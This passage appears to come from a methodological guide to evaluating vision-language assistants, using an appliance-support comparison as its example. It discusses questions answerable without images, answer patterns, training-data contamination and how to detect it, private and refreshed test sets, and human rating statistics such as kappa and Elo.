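These figures are not directly comparable. MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Guo and colleagues used open-ended questions, which are harder to guess, and told the model not to guess when it lacked information. Given what Asadi and colleagues found about prompts, the 6.6% may be too low. The model passed only 4 of the 522 items on all three blind attempts, but it passed 67 at least once. Most of those 67 were questions with two possible answers. One of the others was about the process that had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The model answered that it was a flash flood or a debris flow,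 and invented uprooted trees as evidence.

Han and colleagues' result shows that filtering once is not enough. Their questions had passed an image-removal check, yet the models kept well over half of their accuracy without the images. Only 9.2% of the replies given without images explicitly said that necessary visual evidence was missing, but the prompt had asked for an answer.

### Patterns in the answers

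A model can also do well without images because some answers are much more common than others. Brown and colleagues point out that "2" is the answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. In another benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

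An ordinary no-image test can miss such patterns because a model may not have learned them yet. Brown and colleagues therefore split a test set into parts, trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers in all but one part, and tested it on the part left out, repeating this until every part had been left out once. Before training, the model scored about 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. After training, it scored 29.5% on MMStar and 39.1% on the VSI-Bench questions, which had much stronger patterns.

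A set of 100 questions is too small for this method, but the appliance team can list its reference answers instead. If the correct programme is "Cotton 40" for 15 of the 25 questions about settings, the team should find photos and questions with other answers.

### Rewriting or dropping weak items

Rewriting a guessable question is usually better than deleting it, because deletion changes the mix of questions. When Brown and colleagues removed the most guessable 54% of VSI-Bench, they lost 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The appliance team has planned 25 questions for each task, so it should replace any it drops with others of the same kind.

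A strict rule for deletion also removes sound items. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions by luck. If the appliance team filtered only on A's answers without the photo, it would tend to remove questions that A also gets right with the photo, and A's score would fall more than B's. The team can avoid this by running the test on other models, or by treating A and B in exactly the same way.

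Automatic sorting doesn't replace reading the items. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 3,000 questions by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Labels based directly on models' accuracy with and without each part agreed with the human labels 41.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for random labels. The researchers' own method, which also analyses the content of each item, reached 61.3%. The human labels are also uncertain, because they depend on what the annotators know.

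### Items drafted by a model

A model can draft thousands of instructions for less than people would charge to write a few hundred, but the drafts tend to resemble one another. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Instruct*, started with 43 instructions written by hand. They gave ChatGPT a few of these and a machine-written description of an image, and asked it for a new instruction. This produced about 50,000 drafts, many of them near-duplicates or tied to details such as a product name. The researchers then grouped similar drafts and had ChatGPT merge each group, which left about 300 instructions.

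Errors can also pass from one step to the next. If the description mistakes a dryer for a washing machine, the instruction and the reference answer may both repeat the mistake and so agree. ChatGPT also could not ask about anything the description left out. Models that see the image directly avoid this second problem, but they can still misread a dial, and a reference answer from the same model may repeat the error.

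*MM-Instruct* tested models on 33 instructions held out of training, each paired with three hand-picked images. GPT-4 wrote the target answers, and the researchers checked every item by hand. Their 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original LLaVA-1.5 model of the same size in 72% of comparisons. But they had trained it on 234,000 examples from the same process that produced the test instructions, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that style of request. A test built from real users' messages might show a smaller gap.

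The appliance team can best use a model to suggest variations on real support questions and to point out ambiguous wording. A person should still choose the questions and write the reference answers, and neither A nor B should draft them.

### What is lost when a machine reference fails

Bitton and colleagues discarded every item whose GPT-4 reference was wrong, whatever the reason. Their percentages imply that this removed about 86 of roughly 680 items. The number of multi-image items fell from roughly 100 to 63. GPT-4's mistakes caused most of those losses, so the discarded items probably included some of the hardest. One discarded item was a question about a chess position.

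The rule also favours images that are easy to describe. GPT-4 worked from captions, so every item that the rule kept could be solved from a written description. The rule was more likely to remove tasks that depend on details that are hard to put into words, such as a subtle difference between two pictures, even though these are among the tasks that most require an image.

The alternative is to have a person write the reference whenever the model fails, and to drop an item only if people cannot agree on an answer. Rewriting 86 references would have cost about $260, at ten minutes each and $18 an hour.

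## Checking for overlap with training data

A question may require its photo and still be a poor test item, because the assistant's training data may have included both the photo and the answer. This overlap between test items and training data is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score even if the model lacks the ability being tested. The size of the increase depends on what the test items and training data share, and some overlap has no measurable effect.

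### Kinds of overlap

| What the item shares with the training data | Appliance example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | The oven photo is also on a repair forum | The model may know facts about the picture, but not necessarily the answer |
| A near-duplicate image | A cropped copy, or a second photo of the same panel | Depends on whether the answer is still the same |
| A similar question | "What is the model number?" asked about thousands of other labels | Practice at the task, usually harmless |
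| Image, question and answer together | A forum post with the photo, the question and a correct reply | The model can recall the answer without reading the panel |
| The process that produced it | One language model wrote both the test questions and the training questions | The model is used to that style of question and answer |

An advantage gained from training data should count toward an assistant's score only if it would carry over to other users' photos. If assistant A learned the manual for a popular washing machine, that knowledge should count because it will help other owners of the machine too. Assistant A shouldn't get credit for remembering a forum reply about one particular photo, since that won't help anyone else.

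Near-duplicates of test images in the training data can raise or lower a model's score. A cropped copy of a test photo is as useful as the original for recalling the answer. A matching program may also find a second photo of the same oven nearly identical, but if the dial has been turned, the correct answer is different and a model that relies on memory will get it wrong.

A question's text can also leak into training data without its image. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unimodal contamination, where the text was in the training data of the underlying language model, from cross-modal contamination, where the image and text appeared together in later multimodal training. Searching only the multimodal data would miss unimodal contamination.

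Overlap is hardest to notice when the same process produced the training and test data, because no image or sentence has to appear in both. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), along with LLaVA, an early open chat model. To create LLaVA's training data, the researchers gave text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 the captions and object positions of COCO images, and these models wrote 158,000 samples of three types: conversations, detailed descriptions and complex reasoning. For the test, the researchers took 30 COCO images and used the same pipeline to write one question of each type per image, 90 in all.

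LLaVA scored 85.1% on this test, relative to answers that GPT-4 wrote from the captions and object positions. Without instruction training it scored 21.5%. Much of that gap must be real improvement, since the untrained version barely followed instructions. But the test can't separate better understanding of images from familiarity with the pipeline's style in the rest of the gap. For example, LLaVA scored 59.8% on the detailed descriptions when trained only on the conversations, and 75.3% when the other two types of data were added. That gain could come from describing images better or from learning what GPT-4's descriptions look like.

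The same paper has a second test, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), with 24 varied images and 60 questions chosen by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3% on it. Liu and colleagues designed this test to be difficult, so the drop of almost 18 points can't be attributed to the change of process alone. The COCO version is still useful for comparing different training mixes for one model, which is how they used it, but it would be unfair to use it to compare LLaVA with a model that was not trained on the pipeline's output.

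### Searching the training data

Developers who hold the training data can search it for test items. For images, they usually compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision encoder produces. Similar pictures get similar embeddings. Developers measure how close two embeddings are with cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and flag every pair above a chosen threshold.

The result depends heavily on the encoder and the threshold. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. One encoder flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They then looked at all 20 images flagged under the strict setting. The matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients,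 with at most one doubtful case. Appliance panels would cause similar false alarms, because two dishwashers of the same make look alike.

In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) could not find one similarity threshold that suited every dataset, so they converted each image into a sequence of 32 codes and looked for runs of 8 codes, about a quarter of the picture, that also occurred in a training image. For text, they looked for shared runs of 8 words and ignored any run that appeared more than 10 times in the training data, since it was probably a stock phrase.

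A check of more than 20 benchmarks against LLaVA's training data found duplicate images, similar images and similar questions. Overlap exceeded 20% for four well-known benchmarks, including ChartQA and VQA v2. This was expected, because LLaVA's developers had trained on the official training portions of those four. But the overlap makes a high score on them weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar images.

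Searching for matching images and text separately flags too many training samples. Many datasets reuse the same pictures with new questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data company DatologyAI therefore uses a two-stage procedure that removes a training sample only if both its image and its text match a test item.

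1. Compare the sample's image with every test image. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.95, keep the sample.
2. Otherwise, compare the sample's text with the text of every test item, and remove the sample if the overlap with any of them is at least 0.8.

The text overlap is

overlap = (word sequences found in both texts) / (word sequences in the test item)

where a sequence is four consecutive words, or three if the test item has fewer than ten words. Each text is a question followed by its answer. Dividing by the test item's sequences prevents a long training sample from hiding a copied item among other material.

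Suppose the test item is "Which setting browns the top of a lasagne? The grill setting, third from the left." It has 15 words, which make 12 four-word sequences. A training sample that repeats the question with a different answer shares 5 of them, an overlap of 0.42, and stays in the training set. A sample that repeats both the question and the answer scores 1.0 and is removed. The method misses paraphrases, however. A sample that completely rewords the question but gives the same answer shares only the answer's 4 sequences, an overlap of 0.33, so it stays in even though it reveals the answer.

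DatologyAI acknowledges that the procedure also can't remove what the language model memorised in its earlier text training. Some benchmarks need exceptions to the procedure. For those with no usable text, the company matches images alone at a threshold of 0.995 or higher, and for some others it lowered the text threshold.

The procedure checked the training data against 62 test sets and removed 0.19% of it. The company started from about 10 million samples, so this was roughly 19,000 samples, enough to match a good many test items. The 0.19% is a share of the training data, so it doesn't show what fraction of the test items had leaked.

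Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) searched *FineVision*, their open collection of 24 million training samples, for images from 66 public benchmarks. They left the matches in the released dataset because a matching image doesn't prove that a sample is contaminated. They also published their search code and the benchmark embeddings, which a team that takes images from the web could use to check whether any already belong to a public benchmark.

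### Testing a model without its training data

The companies behind A and B don't publish their training data, so the appliance team could only look for signs of memorisation in the assistants' answers. Most such methods change an item slightly and check whether the score falls.

MM-Detect, a tool by Song and colleagues, has two tests of this kind. One shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one moves. The other hides a keyword in a caption and asks the model to fill it in, then repeats this after translating the caption into Chinese and back. A model that does clearly worse on the changed version may have memorised the original.

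To check the tool, they deliberately added 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science set, to the training data of a LLaVA model. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on where in the training data the questions were. Shuffling the options lowered the contaminated models' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points and did not lower the clean model's. The test detected the leak, but most of the undeserved gain remained after the shuffle, so the drop greatly understates the inflation.

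The results for 12 released models are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions, while most models' scores hardly changed on either. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks, as a contrast with older benchmarks that had had more time to leak. Yet the two largest drops across all the caption tests were on Vintage, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Either the Vintage captions had leaked too, or something else lowered the scores, such as awkward wording after the double translation.

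Song and colleagues note that their tests can miss contamination when a model is capable enough to answer the changed version too. They also note that they did not try open-ended questions. The appliance questions have no options to shuffle or captions to complete.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) changes the image instead, so that the correct answer changes too. One item shows a speed limit sign and asks for the limit. The method first picks a different answer option at random. GPT-4o then writes a detailed description of a picture in which that option would be correct, and an image generator draws it, following the outlines of the original. A person discards any picture that doesn't clearly support the new answer. This left 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA, a set about everyday scenes, and roughly a third of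 the 1,500 in MMStar.

If a test item is changed so that its correct answer is different, a model that reads the picture should score about as well as before, and one that has memorised the old answer should score worse. Park and colleagues tested this by training two models on the original test items.

| Model | Original MMStar items | Altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
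| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the test three times over | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test three times over | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The method also worked when the leaked questions were paraphrases. Two older methods, option shuffling and the no-image test, did not reliably separate clean models from contaminated ones. Without images, the contaminated LLaVA model in the table scored 8.7% and the clean one scored 19.4%, so a team relying on the no-image test would have thought the contaminated model was the cleaner one.

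The clean models' large gains show that the altered items are easier, partly because the generator tends to draw the important object larger. A slightly contaminated model could therefore lose some accuracy because of memorisation and still score higher on the altered items than on the originals. The method also works only when the image determines the answer, and the researchers tested it mainly on multiple-choice questions.

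In one experiment, LLaVA was trained once on RealWorldQA mixed into a much larger training set, which is closer to an accidental leak. The model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones, a drop of 8 questions out of 440. The method flagged the leak even though it had not raised the model's score on the original items, where the clean model scored 52.1%.

The appliance team can use the idea without an image generator. Park and colleagues got similar results with pairs of real photographs of related scenes with different answers. The team could photograph each oven twice, with the dial in different positions, and keep one photo of each pair private. If a later version of A did much better on the published photos than on the private ones, the team would have good reason to suspect memorisation.

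A contamination detector needs a control, a model that can't have seen the items. Xu and colleagues tried two methods that look for answers that are unusually predictable for one model compared with others. Both appeared to detect contamination in medical models on SLAKE, but when the researchers added BLIP-2, an older general model with no plausible exposure to medical questions, it produced the same signal. A separate test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in random orders. On the pathology set PathVQA, this test flagged one medical model and also BLIP-2, apparently because the published order groups questions by source slide.

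### What the measured rates show

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, report some of the highest published overlap figures for general benchmarks. They compared three popular benchmarks, SEEDBench, MMBench and MME, with three common training sets. They counted a benchmark image as contaminated if its similarity to a training image exceeded 0.9. For each match, they asked GPT-4 whether the training image's caption gave away the answer to the test question. Across the nine combinations, the highest overlap was 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for image and text together.

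These are maximum rates, and the researchers did not measure any effect on scores. A similarity of 0.9 can also mean that two images only look alike, as with the SLAKE scans. A caption that contains the answer is a weaker clue than the question and answer themselves, because the model would still have to connect the caption to the question. But real training sets are much larger than the ones compared, so the true overlap may be higher.

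Other reported overlap rates vary widely. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that the developers of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, found up to 21.5% overlap with their test sets, while the developers of OpenCLIP, an open version, found 1% to 5%. Developers who checked their own models often concluded that overlap had minimal effect on scores. They had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the experiment with RealWorldQA suggests that it can be true.

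Small specialised datasets can overlap more than large general ones. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese image-search model, reports that 401 of the 558 test images in one Vietnamese caption set (71.9%) were near-duplicates of training images in another. Removing them left 157, too few for the planned test, so the developers added images from the set's training portion.

Overlap is a more serious problem in pathology. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, studied tests in which models answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Most of the public training and test material comes from one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slides carry codes for the patient and the hospital. The researchers could use these codes to match patients exactly, without a similarity threshold. One training set, WSI-Bench,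 included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark and 100% of those in another.

Some pairings had less overlap. One training set shared no patients with any of the four benchmarks. Another shared no patients with its own test set, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a model can pick up clues from those differences even if it never saw the patient in training.

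This audit also checked whether the overlap affected scores. On one benchmark, the model WSI-LLaVA scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on questions about patients in its training data than on questions about other patients, but the evidence is weak. The 7.5-point gap compares 78 questions about training patients with only 14 about the others, and one more correct answer among the 14 would have nearly eliminated that gap. The largest comparison has 58 questions about new patients and a gap of 3.8 points, which could easily be chance. The audit describes its four comparisons as independent, but they divide the same test by cancer type and by question type, so some questions may count more than once.

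Published scores don't closely track patient overlap with the training data. On the same benchmark, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5% with 92.3% shared, and PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% shared. The benchmark can't distinguish memorization from skill, so overlap is still a good reason to distrust these scores as evidence about new patients, though the amount of overlap doesn't show how many points to subtract.

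In a comparison between two models, leakage matters when it helps one more than the other. Leaked items that both models have memorised will make both look better and hide real differences between them, while items that only one has memorised can change the winner. OwlEval's borrowed images could have had either effect.

### New photographs

The best protection for a small set is to use images made after the models were trained. The appliance team's volunteers took their photos for this purpose and have not posted them anywhere, so neither assistant can have been trained on them. The team should record when each photo was taken and which version of each assistant it tested.

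The questions need to be checked too. If the team copies a question and its answer from a manufacturer's help page, the text may be in the training data even though the photo is new. Questions from the app's own support desk are safer, as long as the company hasn't published them or used them to train either assistant.

Even when the test photos are new, both assistants' training data probably includes many pictures of the most popular ovens. This is fair as long as the test set contains popular and rare ovens in about the proportions that users own them.

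### Private items

New test items remain unseen only while they are private, but keeping them private makes the results harder to check. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss companies that test language models privately. Some of these companies also do business with the developers whose models they test, which is a conflict of interest. Their annotators' preferences may also favour models trained on data from the same company. This is another overlap in process, and outsiders cannot detect it.

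As a compromise, the owner can let an auditor see part of the set. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a scheme in which the owner locks all the items cryptographically, so that nobody can swap them later, and then opens a sample for the auditor to check. The appliance team could ask an outside colleague to read 10 questions picked at random. That would catch widespread faults but could miss others. If 20 of the 100 questions were flawed, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about one time in ten.

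Another compromise is to publish half the items and keep the rest private. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the FACTS Grounding leaderboard as an example. Readers can inspect the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half may have trained on the public items. With 50 questions in each half, though, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

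The same paper notes that private items don't stay entirely private, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its owner's servers. Their privacy then depends on the company's policy and on everyone who handles the data. Sending the items can't affect the current comparison, because the models have already finished training, but it can affect the next one. A company could write its own answers from the questions and photos. If the team also uses a commercial model as its judge, it will probably send the reference answers too.

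*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests privacy protection for AI agents that work from screenshots, keeps some of its test items private. Whoever runs the model must agree not to train on these items, inspect them by hand or keep them beyond temporary logs. Without that guarantee, the private test should not take place. The benchmark's developers report only overall scores, each tied to fixed versions of the data, prompts and judge. The appliance team can't negotiate such terms with every company, but it can choose a paid service whose terms rule out training on customers' data and avoid free chat websites that reserve the right to train on it.

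### Replacing items regularly

Updating a test set with new questions can also reduce overlap with training data. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench. The system searches the web for recent images suited to each MMBench task, has GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write questions, and checks the answers with separate vision tools and a text-only model. One update produces about 5,900 multiple-choice questions in one to two hours for about $30.

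People who checked samples of the questions found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. That is good for the price, but it implies more than 200 wrong answers in the full set. At the same rate, the appliance set would have about 4 wrong answers out of 100, enough to matter in a close comparison.

Updating the questions makes results harder to compare over time. Six models ranked in a similar order on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For individual tasks the correlation was only 0.43, so a model's strengths and weaknesses could look quite different after an update. A model that scores 5 points higher on the new version may have improved, or the questions may be easier.

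The researchers also looked for memorisation by comparing how confident Qwen2.5-VL was on the original questions and on paraphrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in confidence was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new version, both statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL is older than the models that wrote the new questions, so it can't have trained on them, and something other than memorised test items must account for part of the difference. The drop between versions is evidence that the new one is less contaminated, but the individual figures are weaker evidence of how much contamination there is.

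Machine-written updates may also bring back the problem with LLaVA-Bench (COCO). If a developer trains its next model on questions and answers from GPT-5 Mini, the test will resemble the training data in style even though every test image is new.

If the appliance team repeats its comparison next year, it could replace 25 of the 100 questions, drawing evenly from the four tasks, and run both assistants on the old and new questions. It should report scores on the 75 unchanged questions separately. A change in those scores can't be due to different questions, although by then the 75 questions will have been on both companies' servers for a year.

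## Scoring answers with human raters

The appliance team now has 200 answers to score, one from each assistant to each of the 100 questions. Many researchers leave most of this work to a model judge, but they still need some human ratings to check the judge against.

### Setting up the rating

A sound procedure for the team has five steps:

1. Write a guideline that defines an acceptable answer, with examples for each of the four tasks.
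2. Give the raters 20 practice answers to mark on their own, discuss the differences and clarify the guideline.
3. Remove the assistants' names and put the answers in a different random order for each rater.
4. Have three raters mark all 200 answers independently.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote.

At two minutes per answer, the 600 decisions would take 20 hours.

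The appliance team could tell raters to accept an answer if a user who followed it would safely get the right result, because "accept good answers" is too vague to be a guideline. For their caption comparison, Cheng and colleagues wrote a first guideline after a trial on 100 captions, then revised it in meetings with all the raters. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected human choices between answers to test how well model judges apply separate criteria. Its nine raters, all doctoral students in computer science, marked 20 practice examples alone and then discussed them until they agreed. The appliance team should take its practice answers from the pilot questions, so that raters don't discuss the answers used in the real comparison.

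Hiding the assistants' names doesn't help if an answer mentions the company that made the assistant. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual ideas from text-only models, raters could flag answers that seemed to reveal their source. The appliance team can delete such remarks but should keep the formatting that users would see.

Raters should see answers in random order because they get tired and their standards drift. For *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), every rater judged the same 350 pairs, but in a different order and with the left and right sides swapped at random. Each rater should also score answers from both assistants. If a strict rater scored only assistant A's answers and a lenient one only B's, B would have an unfair advantage.

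If each of three raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears when the raters all make the same mistake, such as overlooking the same small symbol.

The team should choose its rule for disagreements before it sees the results, as with the task weights. Xiong and colleagues kept a judgment only if all three raters chose the same answer, or if two did and the third called a tie. That gives clean labels for testing a judge. It would be a poor rule for comparing assistants because it removes the answers that are hardest to assess, while a majority vote keeps all 200.

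### Grades, acceptance and choices

| Format | What the rater decides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grades | How good one answer is | Raters draw the lines between grades differently, and an average treats every step as equal |
| Accept or reject | Whether one answer is good enough | Differences in quality among accepted answers, and among rejected ones |
| Forced choice | Which of two answers is better | Whether either is good, and whether the rater saw any difference |
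| Choice with ties | Which of two answers is better, if either | Whether either is good, and slight preferences if raters call ties too readily |

Grades such as OwlEval's A to D contain the most detail, but raters find them hard to apply consistently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites evidence that fine scales produce more variation than two-way labels. It also notes that ratings and pairwise choices measure related but different things, so they may give different results.

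Acceptance votes suit claims about how often answers are good enough. *CONTEXTUAL* (Wadhawan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used them for questions about images containing text, such as maps, clocks and memes. It collected answers to 280 questions from five systems and from people, 1,680 answers in all. Three crowdworkers independently judged each answer, seeing the image, the question and a reference answer but not the answer's source. The majority vote decided whether the answer was accepted. GPT-4V's acceptance rate was 49.3%, compared with 80.1% for the answers written by people. The ratings cost $1,000, or about 20 cents per vote.

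Ormazabal and colleagues used a different design to compare Reka's models with their rivals. People from an outside company rated up to four unlabelled answers to the same prompt, from models drawn at random. The researchers turned these ratings into pairwise preferences and left out the weakest ones. This measures which models people prefer, but not how often any of them gives an acceptable answer. Leaving out weak preferences also tends to widen the gaps between models. If raters clearly preferred model A on 45 questions and model B on 25, and had only a slight preference on 30, A's win rate would be 64% without the slight preferences and 60% if those split evenly.

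When raters must choose one answer from each pair, no pair is lost to a tie, but raters with no preference still cast a vote. In VisIT-Bench, Bitton and colleagues had five crowdworkers choose the better answer in each pair, picking arbitrarily if the two seemed equal. For 690 pairs of model answers, the vote was unanimous on 336, four to one on 200 and three to two on 154. Random voting would produce a three-to-two split 62.5% of the time, so a result that close is weak evidence that either answer is better.

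Allowing ties prevents arbitrary votes but also lets raters avoid difficult decisions. The guideline for *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* prohibits using a tie to express uncertainty when one answer has a clear advantage. Xiong and colleagues limited ties to under 10%. A tie can also mean either two good answers or two bad ones. *MONET* (2026), a large collection of captioned images, includes a caption comparison with separate options for "both are good" and "neither". Its developers counted "both are good" as a draw and discarded "neither", but the appliance team should report both because a question that both assistants fail matters to users.

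Ties are also poor evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In each set, including VisionArena, roughly 30 to 40% of the votes were ties. In a sample of text-only votes, ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. If both assistants correctly read a model number on a label, the tie may only show that the label was easy to read.

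The appliance team's claim is about acceptable answers, so its raters should mark each answer as acceptable or not. When both answers to a question pass, the team could also ask raters to choose between them.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

The usual summary of pairwise choices is the win rate. If raters prefer model A on 50 questions and model B on 30, and call 20 ties, A's win rate is 60% when each tie counts as half a win and 62.5% when ties are left out. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either figure.

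With many models, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. In Reka's comparison, GPT-4V had a rating of 1201 and Reka Core 1130. The 71-point gap makes 10^(−71/400) about 0.665, so GPT-4V's expected win rate against Reka Core is 1/1.665, or about 60%. This rate depends only on the gap, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change it. GPT-4V's overall win rate in the same table is 79.4%, apparently because its opponents included some much weaker models.

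In the original method, ratings change after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected win rate)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. If K is 20, GPT-4V would gain 8 points for beating Core, but lose 12 for a defeat and 2 for a draw. A draw brings the ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues skipped the updates for draws, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, with relative gains averaging 0.5 to 3% across four rating systems.

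Updating one vote at a time also makes the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, avoids this by using the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Each tie counts as half a win for each model.

A single rating per model can't accurately predict every matchup. In VisIT-Bench, the reference answers had a rating of 1223 and LLaVA 1085, which implies that the references should win 69% of the time, but they won about 74% of the 244 direct votes. LLaVA also had a higher rating than LLaMA-Adapter but won slightly less often against the references (26.2% versus 27.4%). Differences this small may be chance. The appendix of the VisIT-Bench paper swaps the two ratings in the win-rate formula, but the win rates it reports are correct.

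With only two assistants, Elo ratings add nothing to the win rate.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 appliance answers.

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
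| Rater 1 rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 answers. But if each accepted 80% at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. The raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them rejected.

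If each rater had accepted half the answers, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how often the raters give each mark as well as how careful they are. It also can't show whether the raters are right, since two people who make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. By a common convention, set out in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement, and anything higher almost perfect agreement.

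In recent studies with images, agreement is highest when raters only have to check facts. Raters for *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) marked proposed answers to questions about images as correct or incorrect. They agreed 98.3% of the time, but alpha was 0.86 because nearly all the answers got the same mark, which raised chance agreement to about 88%. For *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), two of the researchers checked whether a program had scored answers correctly against known solutions, with a kappa of 0.92.

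Raters agree less on open-ended answers. In a study by Xiong and colleagues, trained raters judged one criterion at a time and reached a kappa of 0.805 for answers to reasoning problems and 0.718 for open-ended ones. In *RECAP* (2026), ten trained raters ranked answers to 100 image-based items. Their kappa was 0.55 for how well the answers were grounded in the image and 0.48 for coherence. By the usual convention 0.55 is moderate, though the paper calls it "substantial". The VisIT-Bench votes imply that two raters picked the same answer about 75% of the time, a kappa of about 0.50 if chance agreement is 50%.

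Raters may barely agree about style. In *GroundCap* (2025), raters of automatic captions had an alpha of 0.62 for whether the objects were right but 0.03 for language quality. The low figure may be partly because the captions were all about equally well written, which left little difference to agree on. The appliance team can expect good agreement about model numbers and less about whether steps are clear enough.

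### What raters get wrong

OwlEval's graders were rating their own model, which gave them a reason to be generous. Hiding the models' names may not solve this, because developers can recognise their model's style. Four of the researchers behind the caption comparison by Cheng and colleagues were also raters, but they had less at stake because they were comparing existing models. Reka used outside raters, which was a better safeguard, although the company still chose the prompts.

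Raters also miss small details. Cheng and colleagues found that even careful human captions sometimes left out details that GPT-4o had detected, such as a poster in a window. A rater who overlooked the poster might mark a correct caption as wrong. For *VCap* (2026), raters checked one statement at a time against the image, zooming in when needed, before they looked at the caption. In *PoSh* (2025), raters received a correct description with each image and marked the exact words that were wrong in the model's version or missing from it. The appliance team should at least give raters the full-size photo and a way to zoom in.

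Raters can't check some claims just by looking at the image. A rater who doesn't know what error code E18 means may accept any confident explanation, so the team should supply the relevant page of the manual. A reference answer also helps, but it can lead raters to reject a correct answer that is worded differently or takes another approach. The crowdworkers in *CONTEXTUAL* rejected about a fifth of the answers written by people. Many of those answers were probably wrong, but some may have been correct and merely different from the reference.

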